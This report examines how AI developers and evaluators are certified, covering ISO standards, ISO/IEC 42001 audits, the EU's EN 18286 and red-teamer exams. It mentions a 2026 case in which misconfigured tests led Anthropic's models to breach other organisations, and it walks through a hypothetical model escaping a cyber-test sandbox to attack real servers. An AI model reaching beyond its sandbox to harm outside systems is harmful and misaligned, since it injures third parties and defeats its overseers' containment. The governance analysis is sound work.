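# Certifying AI developers and evaluators: individual credentials and organisational safety management systems

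## What is certified, and how a certificate could predict safety

Certification is a statement by an outside body that a person, organisation or product meets a stated standard. Shipping, aviation, health care and manufacturing have used it for decades, but artificial intelligence is only starting to. Buyers and regulators of an AI system can ask who tested it and whether those people were competent. They can also ask how the company manages its work, including who can stop a release, how staff report problems and what happens to unwelcome test results.

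Both questions apply to the developer that builds a system and to the AI evaluator, the person or firm that tests the system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. There are therefore four kinds of certificate holder.

| | Person | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A named safety officer with a personal credential | A company with a certified management system |
| Evaluator | A red-teamer who has passed an examination | An accredited testing firm |

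A red-teamer is an evaluator who looks for failures by acting as an adversary. A personal credential is a certificate or licence that an individual holds, usually after an examination, some experience or both. A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles, procedures and reviews for a given purpose. Sales documents can blur these categories. Employing forty certified red-teamers does not show what a testing firm does with their findings, and a developer with a certified management system may still employ testers whose skill no outsider has examined.

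The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), proposed that AI assurance firms and the individual professionals inside them could both hold certificates as evidence of expertise. CDEI had spoken to experts in fields from nuclear safety to medical devices, and in all of them certification was among the last parts of governance to mature. Principles, standards and ways of checking had to develop first.

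### Certificates, licences and the bodies behind them

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint standards. Their vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), reserves the word "certification" for statements by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A developer's statement vouching for itself is a "declaration". Under a note in the standard, work that an outside consultant does on a company's behalf and under its control counts as the company's own, so an external red team that a developer hires and directs is not a third party.

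Accreditation is recognition that a body is competent to certify, test or audit, but people use the word loosely. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator, records its use both for checking products and providers and for checking the organisations that do that checking. In health care, it usually means certifying a hospital. A licence is permission that the law requires before someone may do something, such as drive a car. A voluntary certificate is not a legal requirement, so someone who fails to get one can carry on working. Registration is an entry on an official list and may involve no test of competence.

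ISO's committees write the standard, but ISO does not issue certificates, according to its certification page. An "ISO-certified" company holds a certificate from a separate firm, called a certification body, which audits the company. An accreditation body, usually a national one such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks the certification body. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) is at the top of this chain. It took over the roles of two older international bodies on 1 January 2026, according to the *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* page of BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures.

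Rule changes pass down this chain. After ISO and IEC revised the standard for certifying persons in March 2026, Global ACI set a 36-month transition, and IAS (2026), an accreditation body, told the certification bodies it accredits that they must comply or lose their accreditation. But certification bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. ISO cautions that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but a buyer who relies on one has no independent check on the auditor's competence.

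Each type of holder has its own standard: ISO/IEC 17024 for persons, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories. The body that certifies a company's management system must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, while the company itself follows a standard such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. Similarly, whoever examines candidates for personal certification must meet ISO/IEC 17024. Laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025 themselves to receive accreditation.

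The three certify different things. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the current edition of ISO/IEC 17024, a certificate covers specific jobs, roles or functions that the holder can perform competently. Competence means being able to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. The examination that measures it can be written, oral, practical or observational. Certification bodies reassess holders periodically.

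According to Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017), a word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifying a company demonstrates that its management system conforms to specified requirements, can consistently achieve the company's stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect. Because the company sets its own policy and objectives, two developers that accept very different levels of risk could both hold a valid certificate, whatever minimum the underlying standard sets.

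Laboratory accreditation fits in more than one column of the table. A joint communiqué from ISO, ILAC and IAF (the last two since replaced by Global ACI) states that a laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025 has met requirements for both its technical competence and its management system.

A certificate covers only the activities, sites and products in its scope, so a developer could certify the division that sells a chatbot and leave out the one that trains the models. To keep a certificate valid, certification bodies repeat their checks at intervals, a process called surveillance. They can also suspend or withdraw the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

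### The parts of a safety management system

An organisation uses a safety management system to find hazards, control risks, check that the controls work and correct them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026), calls it a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk". A companion page, the FAA's *Safety Management System*, divides it into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. A hypothetical developer of an AI agent that writes and runs code can show what each part would involve.

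Safety policy is senior managers' written commitment to safety. It sets objectives, assigns accountability, and gives employees a way to report problems and have them resolved. At the AI company, it would name the executive who can halt a release.

Safety risk management has five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess whether it is acceptable, and control it. For example, an AI developer notes that its agent runs commands inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The developer identifies escape to the open internet as a hazard, estimates how likely and harmful an escape would be, decides that the risk is too high, and cuts the sandbox's network connection.

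Safety assurance begins once the five steps are done and the control is in place, and a safety management system is incomplete without it. The company gathers data through audits, staff reports and routine monitoring to check whether the control works. If the logs show that some traffic still gets out because somebody failed to apply the control, the company corrects that failure. If the control itself was inadequate, the company sends the problem back to risk management for a new analysis.

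Safety promotion covers training, sharing lessons from past failures, and gradually building a culture in which people speak up. It also includes matching staff competence to the system's requirements, so a well-run organisational scheme addresses individual competence too.

The FAA's *SMS Explained* lists among the benefits of a safety management system a way for companies to demonstrate "safety management capability before system failures occur". This appeals to regulators where accidents are rare and severe, because they don't want to wait for a track record. Whether companies with this capability have fewer accidents is an empirical question, and the standards do not settle it.

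### Selection and effect

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) explain in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that companies and their customers increasingly look to workplace safety standards, but these standards only require certain processes and procedures, so it was largely unknown whether certified companies were safer. If they are, there are two possible reasons. The selection effect is the part of the difference that existed before certification, because safer people or firms seek certificates. The certification effect is the part that certification itself caused. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) describe the same dispute over ISO 9000, a series of quality-management standards adopted at sites worldwide. Some expected it to improve companies internally, while others thought it was too generic to improve anything but still a usable signal of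 good management.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the distinction. It compares injuries per 100 workers per year in two groups of firms, before and after one group obtains a certificate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Non-joiners | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The later gap between joiners and non-joiners is 1.8. Of that, 1.0 existed at the start and is due to selection. The remaining 0.8 is the effect of certification, assuming the joiners' rate would have stayed at 4.0 without the certificate. We can test that assumption against the non-joiners' rate. If it had also fallen, from 5.0 to 4.6, the natural interpretation would be that something lowered both groups' rates by 0.4, and that the certificate accounted for only the other 0.4 of the joiners' improvement.

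A buyer may care only about the gap in injury rates between certified and uncertified firms. Someone choosing between two suppliers with 500 workers each would expect 16 injuries a year at the certified one and 25 at the other, and it doesn't matter to that buyer that five of the nine-injury difference existed before certification. A lawmaker who wants to make the certificate compulsory needs to know its effect. If the reduction of 0.8 carries over, the rate at firms that hadn't joined would fall from 5.0 to 4.2 injuries per 100 workers a year, not to the 3.2 a lawmaker would promise by mistaking the gap for the effect. Even 4.2 is a guess, since firms forced to certify might do the paperwork and little else, or might improve more because they have more to fix.

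Compulsory certification also stops buyers from using the certificate to tell safer firms from less safe ones, because every firm holds it. Heavy demand from buyers could partly have the same effect without any law, by leading firms with no particular interest in safety to get certified to win contracts.

A licence complicates this because it can work by selection. If the law bars people who fail a test from doing the work, average safety can improve even if the test teaches nobody anything. This requires the test to distinguish unsafe people from safe ones, and some unsafe people to fail it.

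Both estimates can be wrong, for different reasons. The gap misleads a buyer when the two groups do different work (an office against a foundry), when the certificate covers a site other than the one supplying the buyer, or when the groups count injuries differently. Good management systems encourage reporting, so a certified firm may record more injuries while having fewer. A firm anxious to keep its certificate may record fewer injuries while having more.

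The effect of certification is harder to estimate. Companies often reform after a bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary with or without a certificate, which would inflate the estimate. A new chief executive who introduces certification and better machinery together would also inflate it. Improvements made while preparing for the audit would lower it. If the certified companies had fallen from 4.4 to 4.0 during that preparation, a comparison starting at 4.0 would count the 0.4 drop as selection rather than as part of the effect.

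In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those adopting ISO 9001 went out of business far less often than non-adopters. A study that looks only at surviving firms has therefore lost more of its non-adopters. If the failed firms were also the more dangerous ones, the remaining non-adopters look safer than the original group was, which biases estimates of the standard's effect on safety. This matters little to a buyer, who is choosing only among surviving firms.

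### Skilled people, or well-run organisations

One argument for certifying individuals is that testing an AI system takes skill. Testers must judge what to try, when to stop, and whether an odd result is a fault in the system or in the test. A weak tester can follow every procedure and still miss a fault. An examination measures this skill more directly than an audit of the employer's documents could. The other argument is accountability. A credential that its issuer can withdraw gives holders something personal to lose, and they keep it when they change jobs. A tester under pressure to sign off early can at least answer that they would lose their certificate for doing so.

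Certifying individual testers has limits. A tester may report accurately and be overruled, receive an older version of the model than the one the company plans to ship, or get three days for work that needs three weeks. Managers make these decisions, which an examination cannot control. Bonuses that depend on the release date can also work against the tester. Some failures occur even when everyone does their job competently. For example, a red-teamer may find a flaw and an engineer may fix it in one copy of the software, but a release manager then ships another copy. In its guidance, the FAA asks for special attention to such handoffs between departments or with contractors, and to how authority, responsibility and communication flow across them.

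If the organisational argument is right, management systems should help most where work is complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is little slack between steps. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 listed US manufacturers and found that the gains following a workplace-safety certificate were larger where complexity and coupling were greater. This supports the argument for AI only indirectly, because the firms were manufacturers and had chosen to seek the certificate.

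Organisational certification has its own weakness, because the auditor mostly sees what the company has documented and chosen to put in scope. A company can have a procedure for escalating bad test results, pass an audit of it, and still fail to follow it in the week before a launch. Much then depends on whether the person with the bad result is competent enough to trust it and secure enough in their job to insist that others act on it.

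## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying a developer's AI management system

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can seek a certificate. In 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) counted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Several of these are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

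The standard is voluntary, but a customer can insist on certification. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, gives the example of Microsoft's supplier programme, which requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to get certified. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells these audits.

### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's other management-system standards.

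| Clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out whom its AI affects and what they need, and set the boundary of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility and authority |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and up-to-date documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes |
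| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. The company first writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies its AI risks, estimates how likely each one is and how it would affect the company, individuals and society, and compares the results with those criteria. It also assesses how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects good applicants, its maker may lose almost nothing, but this impact assessment should record the applicants' loss.

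The company then chooses controls, which are specific measures against the risks. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users, responsible use, and dealings with suppliers and customers.

A company can choose which of the annex's 38 controls to apply, although Sigman counts compliance with them among the requirements for certification. According to Google Cloud's compliance page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) also describe the controls as selectable in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British certification body BSI. The company must compare its choices with the annex and write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and gives its reasons for including some and leaving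 out others.

As with other management systems, the company sets its own acceptable level of risk and can change it. Suppose a developer has a written rule against releasing any model that can break into a poorly defended company network without human help. If it relaxes that rule a month before launching such a model, an auditor has no ground in ISO/IEC 42001 for failing the developer, provided the right managers approved the change and updated the documents. An auditor could object if the developer had never assessed the risk, had broken its own criteria, or had let someone without authority accept the risk.

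### From the first audit to renewal

Certification bodies audit in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policies and other documents to judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor looks for evidence that the system works in practice by interviewing staff, observing processes and checking the controls. Sigman says stage 1 typically takes one or two days, and stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the size of the scope. The company has to deal with any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, before the certification body issues a certificate.

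The certificate lasts three years, after which a full audit is due again. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit that concentrates on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. The company's choice of scope and its risk criteria fall under clauses 4 and 6, so they probably get less attention in those years.

EY CertifyPoint (2026), a certification body, warns on Google's quality management certificate that auditing by sample has inherent limits and that the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. That certificate covers a different standard, but CEPA gives a similar caution about ISO/IEC 42001. It says a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude, but does give corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how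 the company manages AI.

Sigman recalls an organisation that announced it was the first to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft of the standard was out. He advises companies to use an accredited certification body, though his employer is one and stands to gain from that advice.

### How auditors show that they are competent

An auditor who knows management systems but not machine learning may be unable to tell a sound test of a model from a poor one. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certification bodies' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

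Much of ISO (2025) concerns individuals, judging by its contents list. The standard separates generic from specific technical competence, and the specific requirements run to about three pages. Another clause covers how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience. The standard also has rules on conflicts of interest and on using outside auditors and technical experts. A binding annex governs audit time, which limits how far a certification body can win clients by offering a shorter audit.

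Certifying an organisation therefore depends on assessing individual auditors. The certification body assesses its own auditors, and an accreditation body reviews how it did so. Sigman describes accreditors checking the competence of audit teams, observing an audit and repeating the whole review every year. This process does check auditors' competence, but it does not give them a personal credential.

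It also applies to the auditors, who are not the people testing the models. The developer decides under clause 7 what competence its red-teamers need and keeps evidence that they have it, which an auditor can ask to see. A degree, a training record or some years of experience may be enough if it meets the company's requirement, and nobody outside the company has to have examined the tester.

### Which developers hold certificates, and for what

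Google was among the earliest companies to be certified. Manfra (2024), head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced its accredited certificate on 18 December 2024. Google Cloud lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app in the certificate's scope. The list does not include Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models.

Microsoft's certificates also cover specific products. By March 2025 it had one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat from the certification body Mastermind, which Microsoft (2025) says is accredited by IAS. It has another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, which it says Mastermind also issued. Azure AI Foundry lets customers use models built by many companies. Its certificate concerns how Microsoft offers those models, so a buyer can't infer from it how their makers trained them.

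Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. On the usual cycle it would come up for renewal in January 2028. The announcement mentions "rigorous testing and monitoring" but does not state the certificate's scope. An Anthropic support page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* presents the company's external certifications more broadly, as independent validation of its risk frameworks. Whether that description is fair depends on the scope printed on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

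All three companies had their first audits before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Their certification bodies had to meet the general standard, but there was no published international standard for the competence of AI management auditors.

OpenAI describes the widest scope. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its AI management system covers its consumer and business products and models "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". In ISO's vocabulary, an AI producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, so the scope plausibly includes training models. But neither that page nor OpenAI's other compliance pages give the certifier or the date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which certificates cover which products but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one. OpenAI does display a badge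 for the certificate, and CEPA includes the company in its list, so uneven record-keeping is the most likely explanation for the omissions, though a careful buyer would still ask to see the certificate.

For AWS, CEPA reports only that the certificate covers part of its AI operations, and for IBM it gives no scope.

Three activities matter especially at a frontier developer: training models, using them inside the company before release, and testing them for dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computers. OpenAI's wording may cover training, but none of these companies' public descriptions mentions internal use of unreleased models or dangerous-capability tests. The certificates may cover more than the descriptions suggest, particularly where a product's risk assessment draws on tests of the model behind it. Still, the descriptions are mostly for customers, who want to know about the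 product they are buying, and a regulator worried about an unreleased model would learn little from them.

It is early to expect good evidence on whether certification made any of these developers safer, since Google's first three-year cycle ends only in December 2027. Comparing developers is also hard because there are few at the frontier, they differ in many ways besides certification, and they often decide for themselves which incidents to disclose. Anthropic had been certified for over a year when misconfigured tests led its models to breach other organisations in 2026, so certification doesn't rule out such failures. We can't infer from this case whether Anthropic would have had more of them without the certificate.

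### One fault, followed through the clauses

A hypothetical developer tests whether its new models can break into computers. Each test runs in a sandbox that contains practice targets and should have no route to the internet. An engineer copies an old configuration file that leaves a route open. A model looking for its practice target could now find somebody's real server.

The scope set under Clause 4 determines whether an auditor will examine this at all. If the scope is the company's chatbot and API, the test environments may lie outside it. Suppose this developer has included them.

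Clause 5 requires someone to be responsible for keeping the environments closed. The red team orders them and the infrastructure team builds them, so each may assume that the other checks that they are closed. An auditor who interviews both teams has a good chance of noticing this, because their accounts won't match.

Clause 6 requires a risk assessment. The auditor can check whether it covers an open connection, but has to know enough about such tests to notice if it doesn't. If the risk is included, the company may have rated it as very unlikely because the engineers who build the sandboxes said so. Its impact assessment may also cover the people who will use the finished model but leave out the owners of computers that the model could attack during testing. An auditor can question this reasoning but has no outside threshold to hold the company to.

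Suppose the company names a responsible engineer, trains her under clause 7, and requires her to confirm that each sandbox is closed before a test begins. Clause 8 then depends on people doing this every time. An auditor who inspects only a sample is much more likely to find a repeated fault than an isolated one. In an invented example, the company has 200 test environments and the auditor inspects 10 at random. If careless copying has left two of them open, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 10 per cent. If a faulty template has left 40 open, the chance is about 90 per cent.

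Even those figures overstate the audit's effectiveness, because they assume that the auditor tries the connection. A management-system auditor may only look at the signed checklist. The environments may also exist for only a few days at a time, so one built in March would be gone by the time the auditor arrives in January. The auditor would then have only the record of the check, which looks much the same whether the check was done well or badly.

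Under Clause 9, the company should also monitor whether its controls work, for instance by logging traffic that leaves the test network. An auditor can ask to see the alerts and find out who reads them. A company that logs everything but has nobody on duty at weekends could follow its own procedure and still not learn of a weekend attack until Monday.

Clause 10 matters after a near miss. If a tester found and closed an open route out of a sandbox, the company should also have asked why it was open and whether other environments had the same fault. An auditor who finds the repair but no wider search has a nonconformity to report. An outside audit may help most here, since a team in a hurry will often fix the one sandbox and move on.

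If the model gets out and attacks a real server, the developer doesn't automatically lose its certificate. It can record the failure, correct it and show the auditor its analysis. But the certification body doesn't have to wait for the next annual visit, because ISO/IEC 42006 provides for special audits and for suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate.

### The European duty, and why ISO/IEC 42001 falls short of it

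Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk uses include critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement. The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law (text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but Mondaq notes that this does not mean certifying individual competence.

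The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard for Article 17 instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. They circulated a draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), in October 2025 and published the finished standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption of conformity.

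Naderi and colleagues set out what the existing standard lacks when compared with Article 17.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, with selectable controls |
| Procedures for managing data | Selectable controls |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
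| Reporting of serious incidents | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent |

These gaps exist because the two standards have auditors examine different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines the organisation and how it governs AI, while an EN 18286 auditor examines whether the provider's management system keeps each of a defined set of AI products within the law, from design to retirement. The draft therefore treats quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers, so a company could not meet the standard just by meeting goals it set itself.

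BSI sells both kinds of service, so it benefits if companies need two certificates. Its presenters still rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, support, evaluation and improvement, and say that a company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system already has most of the management structure it needs. CEPA, which doesn't sell audits, also concludes that the two standards overlap but aren't interchangeable. It adds that large companies can absorb the duplication, while small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

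The European standard also has a gap for frontier developers. The draft counts a system that a company builds and deploys for internal use as put into service, so keeping a system in-house does not exempt it from the Act. But Article 17 applies only to high-risk uses, which would usually not include a developer's internal coding agent. A developer could still follow EN 18286 voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues reviewed the clauses for such a case and judged about 47 per cent fully assessable and 37 per cent usable after reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent, the regulatory core, would not apply. They warn that unless the company clearly declares what it is measuring itself against, its certified "quality" would be almost meaningless.

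The EU handles the most capable general-purpose models through other provisions and a code of practice that developers can sign. Commitment 8 of the code covers who inside the company manages systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from such a model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework. These commitments resemble clauses 5 and 7 of ISO/IEC 42001, but they apply to the model and its most serious risks regardless of which products the developer has chosen to certify.

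## Personal credentials for AI evaluators and the British plan for a profession

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer decides what its red-teamers need to know and can use its own records as proof that they know it. An outside examination would be better proof. Several organisations now sell such examinations, and the British government wants to build a profession around credentials of this kind.

### Three examinations

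ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in May 2025. Candidates must either hold ISACA's general credential, Certified Information Systems Auditor, or be accountants or internal auditors from a list of professional bodies. Those in the second group must also have a role that focuses on IT audit or advice. ISACA doesn't require any experience with AI.

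The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes, according to *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)*, a course page from the training company Digicomp. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33 per cent of the weight to governance and risk, 46 per cent to AI operations and 21 per cent to auditing tools and techniques. Testing AI systems is one of seven topics under operations. Many of the skills on ISACA's list involve examining an organisation's arrangements, such as its data governance, access controls and incident procedures.

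Someone who passes the exam should therefore be able to read a developer's risk assessment and ask good questions about it, which is much of what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. Passing is weaker evidence that they could find a flaw in a model, because the exam doesn't require candidates to find one.

To keep the credential, holders must complete ten hours of AI training a year and keep their underlying audit qualification active, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. The same hours can count towards other ISACA credentials. Holders renew every three years without taking another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification* entry for the AAIA.

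OffSec, a company that trains security testers, gives AI Red Teamer (OSAI) candidates a proctored exam in which they have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network. Two of the network's ten machines have no weaknesses and are there for realism. The other eight carry 100 points, and candidates need 75 to pass. Each machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, each with a conventional weakness 10, and the server that controls the network 5. These values total 100 only if there are five AI machines. A candidate who breaks into only three of them can get at most 70 points, so nobody can pass on conventional hacking skills alone.

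Candidates then have another 24 hours to write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack by copying and pasting, and OffSec takes off points for gaps. Testing this is sensible because a developer will struggle to fix a flaw it can't reproduce.

The exam is open-book, and OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage, warning that those who don't will "likely find the exam extremely challenging". Red-teamers may well work this way now, but a pass is harder to interpret because it depends on both the candidate's skill and the AI assistant they used. As assistants keep improving, someone who passes in 2028 may have shown less skill than someone who passed in 2026, unless OffSec makes the exam harder each year.

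Both would still hold the certificate, because the OSAI never expires, according to OffSec. People who pass also receive a second designation, OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless they complete continuing education. OffSec expects candidates to have solid grounding in cybersecurity and basic familiarity with AI but, unlike ISACA, doesn't require a prior credential.

On 2 April 2026, Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* announced a third exam, which takes seven days. Candidates assess the AI systems of a simulated company, and the syllabus includes data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and attacks on applications built around a model. Candidates must also submit a commercial-grade report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*.

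One argument for personal credentials is that holders have something to lose if they give in to pressure, but the sanctions attached to these credentials are weak. ISACA can revoke a certificate for cheating in the exam, and OffSec forbids candidates to get help from other people on Discord. These rules protect the exam rather than the public, and a red-teamer who signed off an unsafe model to please a manager would not have broken them. ISACA's certificate holders also agree to a code of professional ethics, which comes closer to addressing that kind of conduct.

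All three issuers describe what they examine, but none offers evidence on its certification pages that holders find more flaws at work than other evaluators do. The practical exams have a better claim to measure the right skill, because breaking into a simulated network resembles part of the job. But candidates know that the network contains planted weaknesses, while a tester examining a new frontier model may have to decide whether to keep searching for a flaw that might not exist. The issuers also earn money from candidates. ISACA sells a review manual and a bank of practice questions, and OffSec sells another attempt to people who have failed and used up theirs. That doesn't make their exams bad, but it gives buyers a reason to want evidence from someone else.

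### Why Britain is starting with people

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that the quality of existing credentials was difficult to judge. In September 2025, none of them came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, so nobody in the usual chain of accreditation was checking the organisations issuing them.

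AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including auditing and red-teaming. DSIT counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of their work.

| Option | What would carry the mark of quality | DSIT's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person, through certification or registration | The profession has no agreed scope, and training for it is patchy |
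| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit or a risk assessment | Best practice is still emerging, and certification is slow and costly |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Firms do very different kinds of work, and few standards exist to check them against |

DSIT put professionalisation first, saying it had the greatest potential in the near term. Firms could use their employees' credentials to show clients their competence, and newcomers would get a clearer way into the field. There was also some demand, since BCS, the British professional body for computing, had already called for a register. DSIT pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council as a model. The council assesses people against one general standard of competence and commitment, and also defines specialisms.

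The case against certifying methods also came partly from cybersecurity. Companies that want a product certified under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, wait six months to a year on average, and many have opted out because of the cost. DSIT also worried that certifying a method for testing AI would suggest that experts agreed on it when they didn't, and would make it harder for firms to change the method as they learned more.

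Some of this applies to people too. If experts disagree about how to audit a model, an examiner can't mark a candidate's answer to that question with much confidence. DSIT partly concedes this, saying that it may be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It also says that certifying the management systems of assurance firms may be the most feasible way to improve those firms in the near term, yet it decided to start with individuals. Perhaps DSIT thought that firms could get such certificates without its help, whereas a profession needs someone to bring it together.

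Under the plan, certification would come later than "professionalisation first" suggests. DSIT said it would convene a consortium of professional bodies and standards organisations. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, help to develop a skills framework for assurance work, and map the information that assurers need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme would follow, possibly beginning with auditors, because auditing is relatively mature. Separately, DSIT set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first round of applications due to open in spring 2026.

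In earlier work, DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess complex systems need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses cost too much and teach too little of practical use.

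The information map addresses the problem that companies under audit may not share what the auditor needs, either to protect commercial secrets or because they haven't kept good records. No exam can solve this, and DSIT treats it as a barrier separate from skills.

### What practitioners said

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people about what a profession would need. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, conducted the interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees worked in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. They included the head of policy at METR, which tests frontier models, and the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, both of which train and certify AI auditors.

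The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, but agreed much less about what the work consists of. People with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for its strict regulatory meaning, while others used it as shorthand that clients would understand. Groves and colleagues concluded that no coherent set of activities could be called AI assurance.

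There was more agreement on knowledge. An assurance professional needs technical skill, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. But the interviewees doubted that one person would be expert in all three, and they preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. This is awkward for personal certification, because a firm could employ ten people with excellent technical credentials and nobody who understands the law its client has to follow. The specialists also have to explain their work to each other, and that ability is hard to test by examining one candidate at a time.

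The skills needed also depend on the type of system. Methods for checking a conventional hiring algorithm for bias are fairly well established, but testing a generative model requires people who can design prompts and cope with answers that vary between attempts. Frontier models raise further questions, such as whether a model can deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. One interviewee thought that evaluating agents, which act with some autonomy, was "80% non-overlapping" with evaluating existing generative models. If that's roughly right, a general AI credential gives a buyer little evidence that the holder can test an agent.

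Nearly all of the interviewees still thought that some certification or accreditation would help, but they had doubts about how it would work:

- Clients may not be able to tell a demanding credential from an easy one. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, said that some "just look nice".
- Experienced evaluators already get work and may not bother. The credential could then become a sign of inexperience, because mostly newcomers would hold it.
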